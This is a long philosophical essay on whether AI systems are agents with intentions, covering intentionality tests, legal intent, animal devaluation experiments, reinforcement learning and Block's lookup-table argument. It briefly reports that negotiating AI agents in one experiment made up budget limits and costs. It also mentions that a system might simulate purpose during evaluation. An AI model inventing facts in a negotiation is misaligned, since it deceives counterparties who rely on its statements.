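- *Goal-directedness* is minimal if attributing goals to the system helps to predict or explain what it does. It is high if the system calculates which action to take from separate representations of what its actions lead to and what those outcomes are worth, a capacity for which Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed criteria in animals.
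- *Autonomy* is the ability to start behaving without someone's prompting and, at higher levels, to learn instead of relying on built-in knowledge.
- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without anyone else's help.
- *Planning* requires the system to have learned that one outcome can be useful for reaching another.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons. It is enough for this, on Dung's proposal, that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

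A bacterium has a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, but it doesn't plan or act for reasons. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, may plan and reason as well as anyone but lack efficacy. There may not be an answer to which is more of an agent overall.

Under the profile, Frankfurt's spider can be an agent in some respects, but only creatures more like Davidson's act intentionally. Where a given machine fits is still debatable. The philosopher Patrick Butlin holds that some reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, already act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions. Dung replies that these systems show only advanced goal-directedness.

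Dung's account is only partly behaviourist. Minimal goals require no particular inner state, but planning depends on how the system acquired its abilities. Two vacuum cleaners could follow the same policy from now on, one because it had learned how its actions lead to useful results and the other because the factory had installed the same rules. Only the one that learned would count as planning.

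Shea would add coherence, which realists have to require separately, to the list. Coherence depends on weighing goals against one another in a stable way. A person at a buffet wants to eat and also wants her friends to think well of her, so she stops before the third plate. If she weighed the two goals differently from minute to minute, she would achieve less of both, however cleverly she pursued each. More sophisticated systems face a greater risk of this, because more elaborate ways of choosing and controlling their behaviour give them more ways to undo their own work.

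This requirement resembles Burge's demand for coordination, as when a paramecium's hairs beat together, but it concerns whether a person's projects fit together over time. It is a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent and are still agents.

### Intention as a pattern of conduct

Instead of dropping intention, one could redefine it as something an observer can measure. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test for AI systems. Evaluators give a system tasks, interrupt and distract it, and score it from 0 to 4 on purpose (*P*), foresight (*F*), volition (*V*), temporal commitment (*T*) and coherence (*C*). Volition means starting things without instruction, and temporal commitment means keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions. The overall score is the average:

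$$\text{FIT}=\frac{P+F+V+T+C}{5}$$

A score below 1 puts the system at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 start at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. In a hypothetical example, a system that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which is level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that a lawyer should then have to approve the key clauses in its contracts. They present the test as a proposal that still needs validation, and warn that a system might simulate purpose during an evaluation without showing it in use.

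Averaging the scores can hide a lack of volition. A system that did nothing without a prompt would score 0 for volition, but with full marks for everything else it would average 3.2 and reach level 3, which is supposed to indicate self-directed pursuit of goals. Evaluators also see only behaviour, yet some of the scoring depends on a system's internal workings. A system gets the lowest mark for purpose if it has "no goal representation", and evaluators judge volition by whether it acts through its own internal control processes.

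Philosophers and courts have long treated purpose, foresight and persistence as signs of intention. The web page for Stanford Law School's *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)* describes intentionality as a property of behaviour, not a mental state, and so treats these signs as intention itself. Davidson wanted to know which of a person's reasons had actually caused them to act, and we can't learn that by scoring behaviour this way. Suppose two drafting systems insert the same clause, one because it predicts that the clause will protect the client and the other because most contracts of that type contain it. They could get the same scores, even for foresight, if both can describe the clause's consequences when an evaluator asks.

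Persistence can also be misleading. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) starts from what intentions do for people, such as committing them to a future action so that they can plan around it. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo doesn't have intentions of this kind, because it commits only to its current move. Yet anyone watching a game would see it work towards a win for hours against an opponent trying to stop it. Its moves form a coherent sequence because each is a good move in the position that the earlier ones produced.

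We could test whether a system is keeping to an earlier commitment or calculating afresh by making another course of action slightly better halfway through and seeing whether the system sticks to the old one. This is still a behavioural test, but it tests for a particular cause of persistence rather than for persistence in general. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) includes causes in its definition of intention.

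### Intent in law

Chiappetta and Mahari borrow their approach from law, where Gervais and Nay defend it at length. They argue that legal intent has never simply described what goes on in someone's mind. Courts use it to decide who is bound, who is to blame and who should bear a risk. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to it because it judged his intent by what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge or intentions to them.

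Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways from which courts infer intent. In one, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the environment introduced failures, such as removing software it needed, blocking its access to files and corrupting its settings. The order and severity of the failures varied at random over fifty trials. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often with all four kinds of failure at once than when the failures were mild, apparently because small repairs wouldn't work and it had to start again with a different approach, sometimes in another programming language.

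In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They reached agreement every time, and they made up budget limits and costs.

These results are good evidence of flexible behaviour but weak evidence of how reliable it is. The agent never changed its goal in fifty trials, but the true rate of goal changes could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The agent also had only one assigned task, so little competed with it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran both experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human direction. Nay also has a commercial interest through his company, Norm Ai. Its post *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* reports that Claude models rose from 7.39 to 9.48 between March 2024 and February 2026 on an "intentionality score" that experts assign.

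Even perfect results would not settle whether the agents have intentions in Davidson's sense. Gervais and Nay accept this, and say that the factors they list do not establish intent "metaphysically". A system might count as acting intentionally in a claim for damages but not under criminal law. The factors include whether the makers designed it to win people's trust, whether anyone can explain how it works, and whether its users are children. The same system, with the same policy, could therefore have legal intent in a school but not in a warehouse. This approach depends on more than what the system does and would do, so it is not even behaviourism about agency.

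So the proposal changes the subject, though that may be sensible for judges. It also fits contract law better than criminal law. The farmer's contract binds him whether or not he was joking, so outward signs are what matter in contract law. Criminal courts also infer intent from conduct, as Gervais and Nay point out with *Morissette v. United States* (1952), but the intent they infer is something beyond the conduct itself. Morissette had openly taken old bomb casings from a military range and sold them for scrap. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury should have decided whether he had meant to steal them or had thought that the government had abandoned them. His conduct would have looked much the same either way. *Definitions of intent for AI derived from common law* (Ashton, 2020) reports that judges in the United Kingdom leave the word "intent" undefined for jurors,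 who presumably rely on their everyday understanding of it.

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the opposite premise, that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that laws that depend on intention might let harmful uses of AI escape liability. The remedies they discuss include attributing an intention anyway and judging conduct by what would have been reasonable. A court could do either without deciding whether the machine had intended anything.

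## The rat at the lever and the test for acting on a goal

A rat in a box presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. On the standard theory of action, the rat acts if it wants the food, believes that pressing will bring it, and presses because of both. But past rewards may have strengthened a tendency to press whenever the lever is in view, in which case food plays no part in why the rat presses now. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the rat likes the pellets, so psychologists found a way to make the rat stop liking them.

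### Spoiling the food

The standard form of the method, called outcome devaluation, comes from *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), by two Cambridge psychologists, Adams and Dickinson. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, they let the rats eat one of the two foods and made them ill afterwards, so that the rats came to refuse it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever and counted presses, without delivering any food.

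Rats that had come to dislike the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed it less than rats that had come to dislike the other food. Illness in general can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. A dislike of the box can't explain it either, because both foods had been given there. The groups differed in whether the food they now disliked was the one pressing had produced, so the rats must have retained something about which food pressing produced.

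The test would show much less if pellets still dropped into the tray. A rat could press out of habit, taste the pellet, dislike it, and then press less because pressing now had an unpleasant result. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats learned to press whichever of two levers a signal indicated. The experimenters then gave some of the rats lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate the food. When tested without food, these rats pressed as much as rats that had never been ill. Once the experimenters delivered food again, they pressed less. Anyone who had run only the second test would have wrongly concluded that the rats had been pressing to get the food all along.

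Adams found in 1982 that long training can remove the effect. Rats that had earned a hundred pellets before the illness pressed less after it, whereas rats that had earned five hundred pressed about as much as their controls. Psychologists call the second group's pressing a habit, like that of a commuter who drives to the old office on the first day of a new job.

It is less clear how reliably practice produces habits. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. The reward schedule also matters. Rats tend to stay sensitive to devaluation when every press has the same chance of producing food, so that faster pressing produces more. Habits form more readily when food becomes available only after a delay, and faster pressing therefore produces little extra.

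The same animal can pass the test in one behaviour and fail it in another. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that rats previously given amphetamine kept pressing a lever for a food they had learned to avoid. Yet rats with the aversion, whatever drug they had received, visited the food tray at only 39% of their earlier rate, compared with 109% for rats without it. The drugged rats had therefore registered the change in the food, but it affected their visits to the tray and not their pressing. The test thus classifies a particular behaviour at a particular stage of training, and a rat that fails it at the lever may still do other things for the sake of food.

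### A belief and a desire

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned the experiment into a general standard in 1990. They held that we should explain an animal's behaviour by beliefs and desires only if the behaviour meets two criteria. The belief criterion requires the behaviour to depend on what the animal has learned about the effect of its action, so that the behaviour changes suitably when the effect changes. The desire criterion requires the behaviour to depend on how much the animal currently values that effect. A rat that presses less for spoiled food, without first tasting the food at the lever, seems to combine what it has learned about pressing the lever with how much it now values the food.

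Meeting the desire criterion alone isn't enough. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported in 2013 that rats learned to shrink from a metal lever whose appearance preceded a squirt of intensely salty water into their mouths. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it. Their behaviour changed as soon as they craved salt, but nibbling did nothing to bring the salt, which had always come whatever they did. It is hard to see what belief about the effects of nibbling could explain why they did it.

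Experimenters can test the belief criterion by making an action counterproductive. On an omission schedule, a signal announces food, and the experimenter withholds the food if the animal approaches. Animals often keep approaching anyway. Heyes and Dickinson, replying to criticism from Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, argued in *Folk psychology won't go away* (1995) that nobody can make sense of this behaviour as rational. An animal that gets nothing for approaching eventually holds back. Holding back then brings it food, and the food makes it start approaching again. If it believed that holding back produced the food, getting the food should have made it keep holding back.

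### Chicks that chased their food away

Heyes and Dickinson doubted that an animal needs a belief about what walking does in order to approach food, even though approaching food is about the most natural example of pursuing a goal. They drew on Hershberger's experiment with forty hungry chicks a few days old (*An approach through the looking-glass*, 1986).

Each chick stood in a narrow alley with a food cup it had already learned to eat from. Photocells followed the chick's silhouette, and a motor moved the cup in whatever direction the chick moved. Let *d*₀ be the starting distance to the cup, *x* the distance the chick walks towards it, and *k* the distance the cup moves for each unit the chick moves. The remaining gap is

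$$d=d_0+(k-1)\,x$$

For the control chicks *k* was ½, so they just had to walk further than usual. For the others *k* was 2, so every centimetre they walked towards the cup added a centimetre to the gap. They could get the food only by walking away from the cup and letting it catch up.

The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute for each trial. When only the cup moved, chicks in the reversed condition reached it on 35% of trials, compared with 99% for the controls. When the walls moved with the cup, the figures were 22% and 94%. Five of the ten chicks in this harder version never mastered even the nearest starting point, 7.6 centimetres from the food. The more active ones ran after the cup and drove it down the alley. But when Hershberger switched the machinery off, every group reached the food at least 96% of the time, so the chicks were neither too weak nor too frightened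 to walk to it.

A torpedo with its rudder connected backwards would fail in the same way, since each correction would enlarge the error. The sight of food seems to have triggered forward steps in the chicks, which works as long as the food doesn't retreat. An animal that understands what its walking achieves would also reach a stationary dish. Walking up to food that stays put is about equally likely on either explanation, so it is little evidence for either.

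One chick did much better, missing the food on only six of its last sixty trials. It stretched its neck, looked above the cup at a piece of shiny tape on the wall, and sidestepped until the tape was straight ahead. When it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away like the other chicks. It may have learned that sidestepping brings food, or success may have strengthened an odd routine. Spoiling the food and then testing the chick with no food present would have helped to decide between these explanations.

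Despite these results, Hershberger still thought that a chick intends to see the food loom larger, and that a feedback loop automatically moves its legs to bring this about. But in that sense of "intends", the torpedo also intends to have the noise of the ship dead ahead. The experiment is evidence that the chicks lacked a belief about the effects of walking, which is more demanding to attribute than an intention of this kind. They may still have wanted food. A driver backing up a trailer for the first time usually steers the wrong way, despite knowing exactly where the trailer should go. But most drivers work it out in an afternoon, and most of these chicks had not done so after a hundred trials.

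### The wasp that repeats its routine

For decades, a favourite example among philosophers and cognitive scientists was the digger wasp *Sphex*, whose behaviour looks purposeful until someone interferes. The female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to look round, and comes out to fetch it. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to look again. She supposedly repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket, forty times in one case. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines, and Daniel Dennett returned to the story over thirty years.

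*The Sphex story* (Keijzer 2013) traces the story to its source and shows that the record is much more mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, as he reported in 1879. He also found a colony of the same species whose wasps took the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw one wasp make the same change after its prey was moved four to seven times. Cognitive scientists went on to quote a 1963 version by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who appears to have taken the story from a book that mentions the Peckhams' result in the next sentence.

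In a much more systematic study published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps, up to fifteen times each. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine and took the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. She thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can stick in the burrow if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some need the trip inside to turn round. A wasp that goes in again may be dealing sensibly with a problem the experimenter hasn't noticed.

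So the wasp is a poor example of rigidity. Moving the cricket also differs from Adams and Dickinson's test, because it shows whether a wasp will drop one step of a sequence but does not change the value of the outcome. Keijzer describes an experiment from around 1940 that comes closer to their test. Gerard Baerends and his future wife gave wasps artificial nests and changed the number of caterpillars inside. A wasp that inspected a nest adjusted how much food she brought to it for the rest of that day and even the next. This could still be a fixed rule that takes the remembered state of the nest as its input, but the rule would have to be far more responsive than the story of the forty crickets suggests.

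### Learning with and without a model

The distinction between habits and goal-directed pressing closely matches one in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. A model-free system stores a value for each action and adjusts it with experience. A model-based system also has a world model, which it uses to predict where an action will lead, and it works out the action's value from that prediction.

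In a well-known model-free method, Q-learning, *Q(s, a)* is the total future reward the system expects from taking action *a* in state *s*. After the action it receives a reward *R*, finds itself in a new state *s′*, and updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *α* sets how fast the system learns, and *γ* sets how much it discounts later rewards. The term in square brackets is the difference between the system's new estimate and its old one.

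Suppose pressing produces a pellet, eating the pellet earns a reward of 1, and *γ* is 0.9. With practice, the value of eating settles at 1 and the value of pressing at 0.9. The experimenter then spoils the pellets while the system is away from the lever, and the value of eating drops to −1. The stored value of pressing is still 0.9, because the system updates it only when it presses and sees what follows. In a test without food, pressing produces no pellets, so this system presses exactly as much as one whose pellets are still good. A model-based system predicts that pressing will produce a pellet and that leaving the pellet, for a reward of 0, is better than eating it, so it has no reason to press.

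Passing the test does not prove that the system looked ahead when it chose. After the experimenter spoiled the pellets, the system might have replayed its memories of pressing the lever and corrected the stored value before it returned. The training method doesn't settle the question either. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind reported that they had used a model-free method to train a network with a memory of recent events, and that the network came to choose as a model-based learner would. When an unusual turn of events led it to a reward, it tended to switch to the choice that usually led there.

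### Which learning systems act for goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's account, on which a system acts if it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state because that state indicates something in the environment. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets this condition. Butlin points out that AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, meets it too. Its internal "panda" pattern produces the label "panda" because the pattern occurs in response to pictures of pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

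Butlin thinks AlexNet and DQN differ in what their learning responds to. AlexNet's trainers gave it the right answer for each picture, and its own answer had no effect on which picture came next. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games using a form of Q-learning, received only the screen and the game score, and each of its moves changed what it faced afterwards. It could therefore learn to make a move that scored nothing but led to a position where high scores were possible. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and counts reinforcement learners as agents because they are capable of it.

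DQN has no world model to search, so this minimal kind of agency doesn't require what Adams and Dickinson's rats displayed. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds a second level, action for reasons, for systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher requirement for agency itself, treating the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions as its essence. By that standard, a plain Q-learner isn't an agent at all. This seems too strict. It implies that a rat stops acting whenever its lever-pressing becomes a habit, so Butlin's two levels fit the rats better.

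His minimal level still depends on how a system acquired its policy, so it isn't purely behavioural. Suppose engineers trained a second network to copy DQN by giving it DQN's move for each screen. The copy could play just as well, but its own training would never have depended on what a move made possible later. Butlin's account seems to imply that the copy lacks DQN's goal, unless it can inherit DQN's history.

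### What a pass is evidence of

Heyes and Dickinson treated belief and desire as a hypothesis about what causes the pressing, rather than defining them as the ability to pass their tests. In *Folk psychology won't go away*, they repeat that no single experiment can definitively refute such a hypothesis. The design of the rat experiment fits this view. The second food is there to rule out a general loss of appetite as the cause, and the empty tray to rule out new learning. A rat pressing from habit would be unlikely to slow down under these conditions, so slowing down is good evidence that the rat had been pressing for the food. This supports the evidential claim, at least for a carefully chosen kind of flexibility.

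A behaviourist about agency can reply that pressing the lever less is also behaviour, and define an agent as anything disposed to pass tests like these. But then flexibility in general is no longer enough for agency, since the control chicks coped with a moving cup. The behaviourist also has to explain why the dispositions that devaluation brings out matter more than the chicks' disposition to keep walking until they reach the food. The obvious explanation is that the dispositions brought out by devaluation indicate a system that knows what its actions lead to and chooses accordingly, which is a claim about its inner states.

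The strength of the evidence depends on the system as well as the test. An experimenter can tell a language model in two consecutive sentences that a lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now poisonous. If the model declines to press the lever, it has combined two statements, which it might do without wanting anything. The text it learned from probably also includes descriptions of the rat experiment. A closer copy of the rat experiment would let the model discover the two facts in separate episodes, use unfamiliar actions and outcomes instead of levers and pellets, and give the model no feedback during the test.

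## The lookup table that answers like a person

A behaviourist can define an agent by everything a system would do in any circumstances, not just by how it behaves in the devaluation test. A machine prepared for that test would then not qualify on that basis alone. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic account of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He held that being intelligent consists in having dispositions, but much more varied ones than fragility. A glass shows that it is fragile by breaking, but a mountaineer can show skill in more ways than anyone could list, such as testing a foothold, waiting for fog to lift or turning back.

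### Habits, skills and practice

A system's past behaviour is a poor guide to its dispositions. A guided torpedo fired straight at a stationary ship never has to correct its course, so its run looks just like that of an unguided one. But only the guided one would have changed course if the ship had moved. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, also distinguish a disposition's strength from its robustness. Strength is how likely the behaviour is under suitable conditions, and robustness is how wide the range of suitable conditions is. A dog that nearly always sits for its owner but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit on command, but not a robust one.

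Ryle distinguished skills from habits. When someone recites the alphabet, each performance copies the last. A skilled driver adjusts to a strange car or an icy road and drives differently afterwards as a result. Ryle said of the skilled person that "the agent is still learning". People form habits through drill, which relies on repetition, but they acquire skills through training, which uses criticism and example to develop their own judgement.

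Kasirzadeh and McGeer use these ideas to separate two kinds of AI. A traditional chess program applies logical rules that its programmers wrote. It doesn't learn from losing, so an opponent can keep beating it with the same strategy. Kasirzadeh and McGeer compare its ability to play with the fragility of glass, a stable property that the glass did nothing to acquire. A reinforcement learner acquires its abilities by trial and error, so they credit it with something closer to the abilities of animals and people. The simplest learners have something like habits, and more advanced ones come nearer to skills. Unlike people, these systems don't lose their abilities without practice, and engineers can copy a finished ability into another machine. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether such a system could understand why one move is better than another, as a skilled person does.

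Copying creates a difficulty for Kasirzadeh and McGeer's distinction, because a new machine that engineers install a trained network in has never practised anything. They accept that a physical duplicate of a skilled animal would have the animal's abilities from the start, so practice can't be necessary. Once engineers stop training a reinforcement learner, it may also be as fixed as the chess program.

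A behaviourist can avoid the difficulty by treating improvement as one more disposition. The chess program would lose again tomorrow, whereas a player who is still learning probably wouldn't. On this view, only what a system would do next matters, including after a defeat or a criticism, and not how it came to be the way it is. This goes further than Ryle, who also counted silent activities such as mental arithmetic as behaviour. It is also the most defensible form of behaviourism about agency, because an observer can't refute it by citing a test that the system happened to pass or fail.

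### A reply for every conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a behavioural test for thinking. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Wong points out that this is in effect also a test of agency, since thinking is something one does. He adds that passing it takes more than agency, and that it is biased against agents who behave unlike people. He cites experiments from 2024 in which judges took OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people for humans 67% of the time.

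Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), improved the Turing test before criticising it. The result of the original test depends on who the judge is. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentioned their father, it asked what else came to mind when they thought of him. Although the program was this simple, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A machine could also pass the original test by luck. Block therefore replaced passing the test with a capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that no judge ever makes. He required only a capacity because someone who is paralysed, or who prefers to look stupid, may be intelligent without being disposed to reply sensibly.

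The improved definition avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. Pain isn't just a way of behaving, because a good enough actor could behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. But it is hard to imagine something stupid that could pretend to be clever perfectly and without limit.

Block then described a machine that does this. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In his thought experiment, a huge team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one side talks sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. It continues like this for the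 hour, whatever the judge types.

The machine has the capacity that was supposed to constitute intelligence, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would do its own thinking, even though people had designed the methods. He therefore rejects the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. But if his lookup-table machine makes a clever pun, some programmer has already thought of that pun for that very conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well he plays.

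### A move for every history

Block thought the same trick would work for a robot. His argument requires the robot's possible observations to be finite in number, which seems harmless. Suppose we met Martians who saw the world as a grid of black and white dots. The grid would have a finite number of patterns, so the Martians could see only a finite number of sequences in a given time. We wouldn't call them unintelligent for that reason.

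For action, Block's machine is a policy written out in full. Suppose a robot makes one of *n* possible observations at each of *T* steps. Its table gives a move for every history of observations,

$$a_t=\pi(o_1,o_2,\ldots,o_t),\qquad 1\le t\le T$$

and the number of entries is

$$N=\sum_{t=1}^{T}n^t=\frac{n\,(n^T-1)}{n-1},\qquad n>1$$

The entries have to be motor commands and not words such as "throw", because calling a motion a throw already assumes something about the robot's mind. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block points out that the motions of throwing could also be a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause.

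Suppose engineers work out what a vacuum cleaner with a map would do after every possible history, and put the resulting table in a machine without a map. When someone moves a chair, the second machine takes the same detour as the first would. A table made from one of Adams and Dickinson's rats would pass the devaluation test, because it would list leaving the lever alone after any history in which the food caused illness. A table can even reproduce learning, since a chess table can list a different move after nine defeats by the same strategy than after one. If the vacuum cleaner with the map is an agent and the one with the table is not, behaviourism about agency is false, because the two would behave identically for as long as the table lasts.

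Whether the table-driven machine is an agent is less obvious than Block's remark about the toaster suggests, because agency may require much less than intelligence. Burge counts a paramecium as an agent, and a fairly small table might reproduce most of a paramecium's behaviour. A determined behaviourist could accept that the table-driven machine is an agent too.

But an intervention would reveal a difference that seems to matter. If an engineer changed the stored location of the charging dock in the vacuum cleaner with the map, the machine would take different routes from all over the house. Flint's robot is similar, since a tiny change to its memory would make it take the ball somewhere new. In the table, changing an entry changes only one move after one history, so the engineer would have to rewrite an enormous number of entries one by one to send the machine to a new dock. The table's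 moves all serve an end, but nothing in the machine keeps them serving it. This would be true even if nobody had written the table. Block allows that his machine's stored conversations could in principle come into existence by themselves, in which case no programmer could be credited with them.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent, but blames its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry while someone whispers the lines to him. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help the behaviourist about agency. A listener who can't hear the whispering can't tell the suitor from a poet, and the two might say the same things in every conversation. They differ in where their words come from, which the behaviourist has to ignore.

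### Tables too large to build

Nobody could build Block's machine. He used an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each remark, saves a great deal of space, but the judge's fifty sentences alone still produce 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

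Robots face the same difficulty. Suppose a vacuum cleaner's only sensor reports once a second whether it has bumped into something. A lookup table covering one minute of readings needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ entries, and one covering an hour needs about 10¹⁰⁸⁴.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque made use of this explosion in 2009. In the philosopher John Searle's well-known Chinese room, a person follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese without understanding any. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, moved the debate to a room with a much simpler task, where it is easier to say what the book would have to contain. Consider a room that has to add ten numbers of twenty digits each. There are 10²⁰ possible values for each number, so a book that simply listed the answers would need

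$$\left(10^{20}\right)^{10}=10^{200}$$

entries. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a schoolchild can add the numbers two at a time, column by column, using only 200 facts: the sum of any two digits, with or without a carried one. The book therefore has to contain a method of adding, and someone who follows the method is adding.

Levesque concludes that even this behaviour is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. The arithmetic supports the slightly weaker conclusion that anything that correctly answers arbitrary sums must contain some compact procedure. A calculator contains such a procedure, but many people would hesitate to say it has mental qualities.

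Block's main reply to the argument from size is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the tapes would fit inside something the size of a head. He adds that a smaller machine might do as well as most people, because people misread questions, lose interest and ramble. It could combine a limited set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's.

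The main reply succeeds against the constitutive claim as philosophers usually understand it. Suppose the laws of nature guarantee that every animal with a heart also has kidneys. Having kidneys still wouldn't consist in having a heart. Similarly, even if the laws of physics guarantee that everything with sufficiently flexible behaviour is an agent, agency could be something other than that behaviour.

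A more modest version of the constitutive claim survives the lookup table objection because the table is physically impossible. An engineer might define "agent" as anything that behaves flexibly enough, because that definition helps predict which machines will get round obstacles. For this purpose, it doesn't matter if the definition gives an odd result for a machine that can't exist. But the definition is a choice about how to use a word, so it can't settle the dispute between people who think that agency is something more.

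A behaviourist could instead add a limit on size to the definition. Block considers a similar proposal from AI, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the amount of searching. He objects that this gives in to psychologism, because it puts a condition on the internal processing. He also thinks that if a system only has to postpone the explosion, some version of his machine may qualify, and that if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not. A limit on physical size is harder to dismiss as an internal condition, since an observer can measure a robot without opening it. But the only plausible reason size would matter to agency is that a small machine has to work out its moves instead of looking them up, which makes size evidence about what is happening inside.

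The argument from size therefore greatly strengthens the evidential claim. In the odds formula, giant tables add nothing to the probability that a non-agent behaves flexibly, because none exist. A language model with a trillion stored numbers is far too small to hold a reply for every conversation, so when it copes with remarks that nobody anticipated, it must be doing something other than looking up replies. Researchers have since proved a more specific claim about internal structure, that sufficiently general agents must contain world models.

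This help has limits, because a small table is possible and will do well if it happens to contain the questions in the test. Testers therefore have to choose situations that the system's makers could not have listed. Ruling out a table also doesn't show that whatever produces the behaviour is an agent. Block imagines a computer that predicts what someone would do by calculating the movements of all the particles in their body, and he thinks this computer isn't intelligent either. Unlike the table, it wouldn't need exponentially more resources to run for longer. But the example is much less convincing than the table. A simulation this detailed also follows what goes on in the person's brain, so someone could reasonably hold that it thinks.

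### When people would change their minds

Wong makes a similar argument against relying on behaviour. Suppose a system met even strict behavioural criteria, and researchers then discovered that nothing in its architecture could plausibly ground agency. He thinks people would surely stop calling it an agent. Yet he also calls architectural approaches chauvinistic, and asks whether anyone has good reasons in advance to think that an unfamiliar architecture can't support agency. If nobody does, it isn't clear how researchers could make the discovery he describes.

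Block allows that beings can be intelligent without processing information as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. This is consistent with psychologism, which excludes only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, as sources of intelligence.

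Wong's claim is persuasive when researchers find something like a table, because they can explain why such a mechanism doesn't support agency. It is much weaker when they find a mechanism they don't recognise. Predicting that people would stop calling the system an agent also doesn't show that they would be right to stop. For example, they might also stop calling a Martian an agent if they found that its head was full of gears.

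Wong's own example, ChatGPT, is a third kind of case. He gave two reasons why researchers at the time doubted that it was an agent, despite its near-human conversation. It did badly on finer-grained tests such as ARC, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and nobody understood how its architecture produced its abilities. The first reason is much weaker for more recent systems. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, did far better on the original version of ARC than earlier language models had. The second is still a reason for caution, but not understanding an architecture doesn't show that it can't support agency. Wong also draws on what is known about ChatGPT's training to suggest that reinforcement learning might give it goals of its own in some sense.

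### Rules that change with use

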